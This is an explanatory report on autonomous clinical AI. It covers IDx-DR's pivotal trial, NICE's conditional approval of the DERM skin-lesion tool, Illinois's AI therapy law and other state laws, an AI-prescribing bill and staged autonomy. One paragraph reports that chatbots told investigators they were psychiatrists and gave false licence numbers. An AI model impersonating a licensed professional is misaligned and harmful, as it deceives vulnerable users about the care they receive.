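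In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, its first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

The main evidence came from a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). In 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The clinics' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the pictures after four hours of training.

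Certified photographers then examined the same patients with better equipment. They took wide-angle stereo photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that shows swelling. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's result. Patients had this second examination even if IDx-DR had cleared them, so the researchers could count the cases it missed.

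IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial but had no access to the system while the trial ran. An outside company locked the software beforehand and held the results.

The researchers could fully analyse results from 819 patients. The experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR detected 173 of those cases. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that a test detects, was 87.2% after a small statistical adjustment. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease that a test clears, was 90.7%. The system got usable images from 96.1% of the patients who had a complete expert grading, although nearly a quarter needed eye drops to widen their pupils.

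The researchers had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA in advance. IDx-DR's estimates beat both, but to meet the formal criteria for success, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial showed convincingly that the system detects more than 75% of cases, but did not establish that it detects more than 85%.

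An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the stricter reference standard and partly to images taken by novices. A regulator that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 in every 100 cases instead of about 13.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 patients

The number of mistakes also depends on how common the disease is. Midway through the trial, the team started to recruit patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure it had enough cases. Of the 500 analysed patients who joined without this selection, 97 (19%) had more than mild retinopathy.

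Suppose that 1,000 such patients take the test, that 20% have the disease, and that every picture is usable. Then 200 have the disease, and IDx-DR detects 87.2% of them, or about 174, and misses the other 26. Of the 800 without the disease, it clears 90.7%, or about 726, and refers 74 needlessly. The second column below shows the same calculation for a clinic where only 10% have the disease.

| Of 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
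|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 174 | 87 |
| Cases missed | 26 | 13 |
| People referred needlessly | 74 | 84 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 70% | 51% |
| Share of cleared patients who have the disease | 3.4% | 1.5% |

A needless referral means an extra appointment and some worry, but it should not lead to needless treatment, because a specialist examines the patient first. A missed case is more serious, but the cases missed in the trial were mostly milder ones. IDx-DR detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. When the count included patients whose swelling showed only on the scan, it detected 47 of 51. Patients with milder disease may lose little by waiting a year if they come back.

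Patients with unusable images also need to see a specialist. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients whose images the system rejected had the disease, so a clinic that sent such patients home without a referral would miss cases.

Ophthalmologists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye with a lens detected between 33% and 73% of cases. If only half of the 200 patients with the disease went to an ophthalmologist who detected 73% of cases, 73 would be found, whereas a clinic that tested everyone with IDx-DR would find 174. Most of that gain would come from testing more people, and there is some evidence that convenient tests increase screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening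 to 100%. However, screening protects patients' sight only if those who test positive then see a specialist.

### Limits on IDx-DR's use, and who pays for its mistakes

According to the FDA's summary, IDx-DR is authorised only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It is available only on prescription, and clinics must use it with one camera, the Topcon NW400. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so it provides no evidence about patients who already have these symptoms.

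The FDA warns patients not to rely on IDx-DR to detect any other disease. Losing a doctor's check for those diseases is a real drawback of removing the doctor. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. IDx-DR gave 6 of them a negative result, though an ophthalmologist might have noticed the enlargement. The system worked as its maker described, but a patient could easily take "negative" to mean that their eyes are healthy.

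Using the software with a different camera requires new evidence. The maker ran another trial at eight primary care sites in 2023 to pair the software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that trial. Rival companies have run similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the AEYE-DS system in more than 1,200 patients.

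*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR takes on contractual liability in place of the clinicians who use it, and calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional. It is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's policy, which makes the human reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the output. The difference makes sense because a family doctor who can't interpret retinal photographs can't catch IDx-DR's mistakes, and few clinics would buy the system if they had to pay for errors they couldn't detect. The maker can measure and reduce those errors, and liability gives it a financial reason to do so.

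Such a contract settles whether the maker or the clinic pays, but an injured patient might still be able to sue both. A clinic that used the wrong camera, or never told a patient about a positive result, would probably have to answer for its own mistake. The maker also needs enough money or insurance to keep its promise. Still, the promise hasn't kept the product off the market, and the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed IDx-DR.

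### How DERM sorts skin lesions

In England, family doctors refer patients with suspicious skin lesions to an urgent pathway, which should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. Over 650,000 people joined it in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not get an answer in time, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only about 6% of urgent referrals lead to a skin cancer diagnosis.

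DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to take some of the other 94% out of the queue. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes the process. A trained staff member photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. DERM labels the lesion as one of three kinds of cancer, one of three kinds of lesion that might be or become cancer, or benign. If the lesion has features of several types, DERM labels it as the most serious of them.

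If the label is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with written advice on what to watch for. In all other cases, a dermatologist looks at the pictures and decides what to do. So DERM, like IDx-DR, makes the final decision only when it finds nothing wrong. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are not eligible for DERM, for example because they are under hair, on the palms or soles, or near a nail.

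DERM has a CE mark, which shows that it meets European device law, as a Class III device, the highest-risk class. The outside body that certifies DERM also reviews the company's safety reports, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. European and US device classes are not equivalent. The FDA put IDx-DR in Class II, the middle of its three classes, although both products let patients leave without a doctor's review.

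### NICE's conditional recommendation

The CE mark allows Skin Analytics to sell DERM for autonomous use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) separately advises on whether the NHS should buy it. NICE's August 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, concluded that DERM needed more research before the NHS could use it.

NICE also published the comments it received on the draft. NHS England argued that reading photographs still takes a dermatologist's time, and that "only the automated AI can genuinely reduce the clinical workforce burden". Researchers at the University of Birmingham agreed that DERM needed more evidence, but thought that some of it, especially on darker skin, should come from use in practice.

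A review panel then decided that the committee behind the draft had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The committee had already accepted that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist, that it could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists, and that hospitals had ways to limit the risks. The panel concluded that the framework called for a recommendation based on those findings. The reversal therefore reflected a different view of how much uncertainty to accept, rather than a new trial.

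NICE's final guidance, published on 1 May 2025, lets the NHS use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. Hospitals must monitor its accuracy, and a health professional must check the result for every patient with black or brown skin. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company does not produce the evidence. These conditions are part of a recommendation and do not legally limit the device. Skin Analytics tells hospitals that the measures to reduce risk are "guidance only" and that it alone must produce the evidence.

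NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists two essential gaps in the evidence on DERM: its effect on the service, including appointments, biopsies, costs and the time patients wait for an answer, and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin. A comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists who read photographs was also listed as essential until March 2026, when NICE downgraded it to supporting evidence. NICE rates the existing evidence on this point as good but indirect. The downgrade is still a pity, because this comparison bears most directly on whether removing the doctor leads to more deaths.

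The evidence on skin colour will accumulate slowly because fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers, according to its maker, Skin Analytics. If the national share applies, fewer than 125 of them were in people from these groups. The company's data show no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considers the numbers too small to rely on. Checking these patients in the meantime adds little work, since Skin Analytics estimates that the rule affects 2% to 4% of patients.

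### A dermatologist's second read or autonomous discharge

Hospitals can use DERM with a second read or autonomously. With a second read, a dermatologist looks at the pictures of every lesion that DERM has labelled benign and can overturn the discharge, which makes this prior review. With autonomous use, the hospital discharges patients with these lesions on DERM's result alone.

NHS England suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second read before moving to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It does not specify how many cases a hospital should check first, or how many missed cancers should delay autonomous use.

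NICE's external reviewers estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a second read by a dermatologist could raise this to about 98%. Suppose that 1,000 eligible patients include 60 with cancer, and that DERM clears 42% of the harmless lesions, as the company's economic model assumes. DERM would discharge about 400 patients, 3 of whom have cancer. Dermatologists would have to read about 400 sets of pictures to find about 2 of those 3 cancers.

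If three quarters of England's urgent referrals were eligible, the difference of two in 1,000 would come to almost 900 cancers a year. Many would be slow-growing, and some patients would return when the lesion changed, but others might trust the letter and wait too long.

The case for accepting this is that it could help patients who are waiting elsewhere. According to several comments on NICE's consultation, including one from a hospital clinician, about a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, the more dangerous skin cancers, are in the routine queue, where 441,000 people were waiting in 2024. If dermatologists spent the time saved on that queue, autonomous use could help find more cancers early, even though DERM misses a few. Skin Analytics estimates that autonomous use would save a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments compared with a second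 read. One reason is that second readers are cautious. At two NHS trusts, they overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges.

Clinical experts advising NICE doubted that autonomous use would free so much time. DERM recognises only a few types of harmless lesion and does not diagnose inflammatory conditions such as psoriasis. A patient whom a doctor would have diagnosed and treated at an urgent appointment may instead leave with a benign result and join the routine queue. This is the main reason NICE wants evidence on the whole service, not just on accuracy.

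### Missed cancers and dermatologists' objections

In its own monitoring, Skin Analytics found DERM's sensitivity to be about 98%, and it reports that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it looks because 94% of urgent referrals are not cancer, so a program that called every lesion benign would be right 94% of the time.

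The same caution applies to *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 white paper that NHS England's outpatient recovery programme commissioned from the consultancy Edge Health. DERM was right in 99.8% of the cases where it ruled out melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Melanoma is rarer than skin cancer as a whole, so both figures would be high even for a poor test. The comparison still favours DERM if the two groups of patients had similar rates of melanoma.

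Two studies tested DERM and dermatologists on the same patients, with mixed results. In one, DERM detected 94% of cancers, compared with 97% for dermatologists who read photographs. In the other, DERM detected 96%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person, but it correctly identified only 45% of the harmless lesions as harmless, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. NICE notes that neither study formally tested whether the two were equivalent.

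In June 2026, dermatologists in Manchester published *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital, where a dermatologist checked every proposed discharge. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%. Second readers reviewed 311 lesions that DERM had been able to assess and referred 80 for in-person appointments. Biopsies of 35 of these found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread.

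Four in 311 is 1.3%, more than twice the 0.5% error rate implied by the company's 99.5% figure. But the sample is small. If the true rate were 0.5%, a hospital would see four or more missed cancers in 311 lesions about 7% of the time. On the other hand, second readers discharged the other 231 patients without a biopsy, so there may have been more cancers that nobody found.

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review "may be premature". They also worry about automation bias. Among lesions biopsied without a second read, DERM's label matched the exact laboratory diagnosis only 28.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. This doesn't make DERM a bad filter, because it is designed to err towards the serious diagnosis, but a dermatologist who sees the label "melanoma" may be swayed by it. The researchers suggest that DERM show only whether a lesion is probably malignant,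 premalignant or benign.

Their study does not show that dermatologists are better than DERM at detecting cancer. Among biopsied lesions that turned out to be cancer, the dermatologists' first diagnosis was cancer in 88.5%, which is lower than DERM's figure. This comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, though, because they had been suspicious enough to order every biopsy.

Dermatologists have generally been more cautious than hostile. In the British Association of Dermatologists' *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK’s most common cancer* (2025), Rubeta Matin, chair of the association's AI working party, said that the technology had "huge promise" but that better services were "not inevitable". The association asked for clearer regulation and more diverse data. Patients' representatives on NICE's committee were more worried. They preferred to have a doctor examine the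 lesion in person and doubted that people would trust a discharge from software alone.

### Evidence before use and evidence during use

The FDA required the trial before clinics could use IDx-DR, and the trial checked the patients the software had cleared. DERM, which the NHS uses, also had several studies and a device certificate before NICE recommended it. But most of the evidence from ordinary use is incomplete, because hospitals do not normally biopsy lesions they believe are harmless.

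The second read has partly filled this gap. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) explains that the company's sensitivity figures drew on cases in which a second reader had overturned DERM's decision to discharge. Autonomous discharge produces no such cases, so unless the company has found another method, a hospital that drops the second read also loses its best measure of how many cancers DERM misses. The reported sensitivity could even rise.

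Researchers could find missed cancers by searching the national cancer registry, which NICE names as a possible source of data, for discharged patients who were later diagnosed with cancer. Hospitals could also send a random tenth of DERM's discharges to a dermatologist. At a hospital with 4,000 discharges a year, the dermatologist would review 400 cases and, at Manchester's rate, find about five missed cancers. Pooling the results from many hospitals would provide enough data to notice if DERM got worse. NICE's plan doesn't require either method or set a minimum sensitivity for DERM.

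Conditional use has advantages over a trial. IDx-DR's trial had only 38 patients with sight-threatening disease on their photographs, and it could not show whether referred patients went to the specialist. Skin Analytics says that DERM has assessed more than 250,000 people, enough to study rare cancers and small groups of patients if someone follows up the patients' outcomes. If DERM works as well as its maker reports, a trial that delayed it by three years would have left many people waiting longer for a diagnosis.

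DERM would be hard to withdraw if the evidence turns out badly. In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would start using it that autumn. The rollout covers another 9 million people and runs for three years. Stanciuc reports that 25 English trusts were already using DERM. Skin Analytics expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early and free 13,500 hours of consultants' time a year. NICE's evidence period ends around May 2028, more than a year before the rollout does. By then, hospitals will have given those hours to other patients, and if DERM were withdrawn they would have to find that time again.

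Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that it had certification for DERM Zero, a new version of its product that makes autonomous assessments using a standard smartphone. NICE's findings on accuracy are based on pictures that trained staff took through a magnifying lens, so they do not automatically apply to the new version.

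## The Illinois therapy law and the case for requiring a human decision

IDx-DR and DERM can clear patients without a doctor because regulators accepted evidence of their error rates. Illinois offers no such route to autonomous use in psychotherapy. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and limits what they may delegate to AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately.

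### What the Act forbids and permits

The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. This rule covers app companies. Further rules cover therapists, who may not let AI do any of the following:

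1. make independent therapeutic decisions
2. interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
3. generate treatment plans or recommendations without the therapist's review and approval
4. detect emotions or mental states

Under the Illinois law, AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it first. But the law bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients and from detecting their emotions, even if a therapist reviews its work. Therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone in distress and interacting with clients to understand their thoughts. A therapist could not use a chatbot like g-AMIE, which interviews the patient and leaves the advice to a doctor, because the interview itself would break the law. A therapist also could not use software that listens to sessions for signs of depression, even if only the therapist saw the result.

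The Illinois law lets therapists use AI for office work, such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to write therapy notes, find outside services for a client, and look for trends in anonymised data, subject to their review. The therapist remains fully responsible for all of it. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and get the client's written consent. Clicking to accept general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

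The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It has no exemption for research or FDA-authorised products, so a company cannot gain permission through good trial results.

The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses but expressly excludes physicians. Because psychiatrists are physicians, the Act's limits on therapists' use of AI do not apply to them. Read literally, the Act would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

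### Enforcement and the response of app companies

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate any suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not give injured users a right to sue, according to Moen (2026) in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*.

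IDFPR does not appear to have announced a penalty under the Act in its first 16 months. Some companies changed their behaviour anyway. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that Ash, an app marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy", had stopped people in Illinois from setting up profiles. Shastri's *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (2025) reported that Earkick found the law "very muddy" and kept its chatbot app available in Illinois. In September 2025, Earkick's website changed its description of the chatbot from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care".

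Companies may be able to comply with the Act by changing how they label their products, because its exemption for self-help materials depends partly on whether the materials purport to offer therapy. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in the Daily Herald whether AI companies could comply simply by adding disclaimers to their websites. IDFPR could cite the Act's broad definition of therapy to reject that approach, but companies won't know whether it will until it brings a case.

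General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap. Shastri notes that many of the state laws do not cover products such as ChatGPT, which are not marketed for therapy but are used for it by an unknown number of people. Ash's maker told Illinois users that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving these chatbots free to cause harm. The argument is fair, although the company has an obvious commercial interest in making it. If a former Ash user turns to ChatGPT, the law has moved that person to a product that was not built for therapy. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

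Illinois has relied on other laws against Character.AI, a website where users talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes an October 2026 filing by 40 attorneys general in the company's bankruptcy. It cites concerns about consumer protection, privacy and children's safety, and does not mention the therapy Act.

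### Similar laws in other states

Nevada's law took effect a month before the Illinois one. According to Moen, it forbids AI providers from claiming that a system is a therapist or doctor, or from offering one "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. It also keeps AI out of school counselling and carries fines of up to $15,000. Rhode Island copied the Illinois text almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine and Tennessee, though Tennessee's law only forbids advertising or representing an AI system as able to act as a qualified mental health professional, which is less than a ban.

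Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI before the first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. Their suppliers may not sell what users type. According to Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, a supplier that files a thorough safety policy with the state gains a defence against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. The supplier does not need trial results to gain this defence.

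In May 2026, Pennsylvania used its existing medical licensing law to sue Character.AI after a chatbot called Emilie told a state investigator that it was a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that chatbots on five other websites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. Licensing law can cover such cases without a new statute, but suing Character.AI did not stop chatbots on other sites from giving false licence numbers.

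California's legislature passed a bill similar to Illinois's law, SB 903, which would have reserved therapy for licensed professionals, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom considered the restrictions too broad, partly because they would have required a professional to approve routine screening results.

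On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which covers clinical care in general. The April version of the bill would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision support software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The signed version requires them to take reasonable steps so that a clinician "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. A hospital could arguably meet that duty even if its doctors never used the ability. However, according to CalMatters, the law also forbids clinics to use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function legally reserved for a licensed person. This would probably stop the dosing tool from sending its own orders. It is less clear whether a Californian clinic could still use IDx-DR, since that depends on whether reading a retinal photograph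 is a reserved function when an FDA-authorised device does it.

### Who answers for a mistake

The general arguments for requiring a human decision do not all support the same rule. One is about accountability. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* reported that Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois Act, said behavioural healthcare should not be replaced by "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". The argument assumes that injured patients need somebody they can hold responsible, that the risk of a lawsuit or a lost licence makes people careful, and that nobody can punish software.

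These premises are reasonable, but the responsible party does not have to be a clinician. A product's maker can accept liability, as the maker of IDx-DR does by contract, and is better able than a doctor to correct the product's faults. A regulator can withdraw a dangerous product's authorisation, which has much the same effect as revoking a clinician's licence.

The reply is weaker for companies with little money. Character.AI is in bankruptcy, so a user with a claim against it may have to compete with its other creditors. A state that wanted to rely on makers' liability would therefore need to require insurance or a reserve fund.

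A person can also be accountable for decisions without approving each one. The director of a hospital laboratory is responsible for thousands of blood results that no doctor checks individually before they go out. A licensed person could be responsible for an AI service in a similar way, with the power to set its limits and stop it.

Clinicians must be free to disagree with AI if the law makes them answerable for it. AB 2575, another California bill that Newsom vetoed on 30 September, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision support software. It would also have limited a defendant's ability to blame a clinician for failing to override the software. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom objected because the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, and that he did not comment on the liability clause. Clinicians in California therefore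 remain responsible for their judgement without the added protection.

### Faults that repeat across patients

A chatbot can repeat the same fault with every user in the same situation, while a therapist's bad habit harms only some of that therapist's own clients. An update can also introduce a fault everywhere overnight. Supporters of human review want a clinician to catch such faults before they reach a patient.

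Suppose a chatbot with 100,000 users gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 200 of them, endangering 500 people. 1,000 therapists with 100 clients each would also endanger 500 people if they made mistakes at the same rate. On average, the harm depends on the error rate, not on whether the errors have one source or many. Once someone discovers the chatbot's fault, the company can also correct it for everyone at once, while 1,000 therapists would each have to change their habits.

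The trouble is discovering it. Individual reviewers are badly placed to do so because each sees few cases. If a therapist reviews the chatbot's answers to 100 clients, the chance that none of them contains the fault is:

(1 − 1/200)^100 ≈ 0.61

About 61% of the therapists would never see the fault, and many of the others would see it once and dismiss it as a one-off. A central team that checked a random 2,000 cases would find about ten examples on average. Case-by-case review can still protect a patient if the dangerous answer is obvious. But the risk of repeated faults is a stronger argument for central monitoring and a way to switch the system off quickly than for requiring a therapist to sign off on every case.

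### Information the software lacks

A clinician in the room may notice that a patient smells of alcohol, has a bruise, or says "fine" in a flat voice. The clinician can also decide to examine something nobody has mentioned. Software works with the data it receives and may not detect that something important is missing. Mario Treto Jr., the head of IDFPR, made a similar argument to Shastri, saying that therapy "is more than just word exchanges" and requires empathy and clinical judgement that AI cannot yet replicate.

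How much this matters depends on the task. A retinal photograph contains nearly everything needed to grade diabetic eye disease, whereas a written chat omits much of what a therapist would observe. Developers can also supply some of the missing information by giving software access to the patient's record and training it to ask further questions, as AMIE does.

A remote reviewer may also lack the information that the software is missing. The doctors who approved g-AMIE's messages, for example, lacked most of it. This argument therefore supports having a clinician meet the patient more than having one sign the output. The Illinois Act is fairly consistent with this, because it requires a licensed person to conduct the therapy, not just approve a chatbot's transcript.

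### Test results and the available alternative

An AI system may not perform as well with patients as it did in testing. IDx-DR detected a smaller share of cases in clinics than in the laboratory, and the Epic Sepsis Model did worse at some hospitals than at others. If nobody can predict how a system will perform in a particular clinic, it seems prudent to have a human check its decisions there.

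Defenders of autonomous use reply that imperfect software may still outperform the human the patient would otherwise see. IDx-DR may well do so, and for patients who would not see a specialist, the alternative is no examination.

For therapy, the best-known evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College tested in people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders. Shastri describes the study, published in March 2025, as the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. After eight weeks, people who used Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who did not, and rated it similarly to a human therapist.

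The trial supports the claim that a carefully built chatbot can be better than nothing, but it did not compare Therabot with a therapist's treatment. A human also monitored every interaction and stepped in if a response was harmful or did not follow the evidence, so the trial, like AMIE's clinic study, cannot show how safe the chatbot would be alone. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, called for larger studies and said the field should be much more cautious.

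Jacobson also pointed out that Illinois had no clear pathway for showing that an app is safe and effective, which is the Act's most serious weakness. Doubt about whether test results carry over to practice is a good reason for a restriction until better evidence arrives, but the Act has no provision for lifting the restriction when it does.

The Act may even obstruct research, because it bans AI therapy offered "to the public" and it is unclear whether study volunteers are the public. A bill, HB 5003, would exempt AI-assisted therapy provided exclusively within a qualified research programme, with a licensed professional taking part. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobby group, supported the exemption and asked for it to be wider. LegiList's *HB 5003* gives the bill's latest recorded action as its move to the House Rules Committee on 27 March 2026. Federal device law, by comparison, lets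 researchers try an unproven device on patients if they follow the investigational rules.

### Irreversible harm and the cost of delay

If a chatbot gives a suicidal person the wrong answer, or a dosing tool sends a fatal order, a doctor who finds the mistake a week later can help prevent similar ones but may be too late to help that patient. Where a single error could kill or permanently injure someone, there is a strong case for a check before the action takes effect, provided that the check works.

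Waiting can also do permanent harm. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that the United States has too few mental health providers and that care is expensive. Wright thought a well-designed chatbot with human monitoring could help people before they reached a crisis, but said no such product was on the market. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, rejected the idea that a shortage justifies giving seriously ill people a bot, calling it "such a privileged position".

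Whether a ban on therapy chatbots reduces serious harm depends on the chatbots' effects, not just on the shortage of therapists. Suppose that 1,000 people are waiting for a therapist. If a chatbot would prevent serious harm to six of them and cause it to two, a ban leaves four more people seriously harmed. If those numbers were reversed, the ban would leave four fewer people seriously harmed. Therabot's trial measured the chatbot's effects only under human monitoring.

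Another reply is that low-risk acts, such as a reminder to practise a breathing exercise, need less review than high-risk ones, such as a change of antidepressant. Newsom's objection to SB 903 partly reflects this view, as does Anthropic's policy of letting insurers automate payment approvals but not refusals.

Sorting acts by risk is difficult because the danger may come from the patient's condition rather than the task. Someone who asks for help with sleep may turn out to be suicidal, and AMIE's clinic study also had patients with unexpected problems. A system that handles only low-risk cases therefore needs a reliable way to detect when a case is no longer low-risk and pass it to a person.

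### Where professional associations stand

American professional bodies mostly accept AI as an assistant but oppose it as a replacement. The American College of Physicians said in 2024 that AI should support doctors' reasoning and decisions, not replace them, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). A California Legislature analysis records that associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists sponsored the state's SB 903. Wright's comments suggest that the American Psychological Association is more open to chatbots with a scientific basis and oversight by federal regulators.

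The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, while a coalition that included physicians' associations opposed an earlier version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Doctors have been more willing to support rules against impersonation. The California Medical Association backed AB 489, a 2025 law that stops AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*.

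These associations also have jobs to protect. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) lists protecting therapists' jobs among the Act's benefits. The associations' arguments may still be right, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to ask for evidence, as it is with Ash or Skin Analytics.

### A federal bill to let AI prescribe

In contrast to the Illinois law, H.R. 238, a bill before the US Congress, would allow an AI system to count as a licensed practitioner, whose prescription federal law requires for many drugs. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill as the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* on 7 January 2025. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, a state statute would have to authorise the system to prescribe, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it.

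Under the bill, a state that passed no such statute would keep its present rules. A device could meet the FDA condition without ordinary approval, either through clearance on the grounds that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or through emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence of effectiveness. The FDA could still insist on strong trials for an AI prescriber, but the bill would not require it to.

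Schweikert argues that medical knowledge is growing too fast for the present system and that AI could save time and money. Doctors quoted by ABC News about the bill were less convinced. Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where Google later tested AMIE, said the technology was not nearly ready for this kind of prescribing. Stephan Fihn of the University of Washington called the bill premature because it did not specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. He expected AI prescribing to come eventually and thought it could be good if developers proved it worked.

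Schweikert's similar 2023 bill never left committee, and H.R. 238 was still in committee in July 2026. Utah has already suspended some of its own rules to allow pilots of AI prescribing.

### Staged autonomy as a middle position

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose that a system should earn the right to act in three stages:

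1. **Monitoring and alerting:** the AI compares the output of rule-based software with the patient's record and flags discrepancies, but takes no action.
2. **Recommendations:** once it has proved reliable, the AI can suggest changes, rank urgent cases and help prepare messages, and a human reviews all of its output.
3. **Limited direct action:** after convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour, the AI can act in a few clearly defined situations under continued supervision.

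Zabolotnii and colleagues want humans to keep final accountability at every stage, and reviewers to concentrate on findings where a mistake would be most dangerous instead of checking every finding equally closely.

The proposal incorporates much of the case for human review but allows the need for review to change with the evidence. Under the Illinois Act, a therapist could use some second-stage tools, such as one that drafts treatment plans, but the AI could never conduct therapy, however successful its record. H.R. 238 would allow direct action without requiring a system to pass through the earlier stages. Under staged autonomy, the dosing tool might first flag doubtful doses, then draft orders, and eventually renew a few low-risk medicines by itself.

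The proposal does not specify how many cases a system must handle, or how few errors it may make, before it moves up a stage. It is a conceptual framework, and Zabolotnii and colleagues report no trial of it. They list measures a hospital could track, including the average time reviewers spend per case, how well the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and the share of its outputs reviewers change.

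That last measure is easy to misread. If doctors change only 1% of the dosing tool's drafts, the drafts may be excellent, or the doctors may be signing them without reading. A hospital that took the low figure as proof of reliability could promote a dangerous tool because its reviewers were careless. To find out which explanation is right, the hospital could slip a few drafts with known errors into a test session and count how many the doctors catch.

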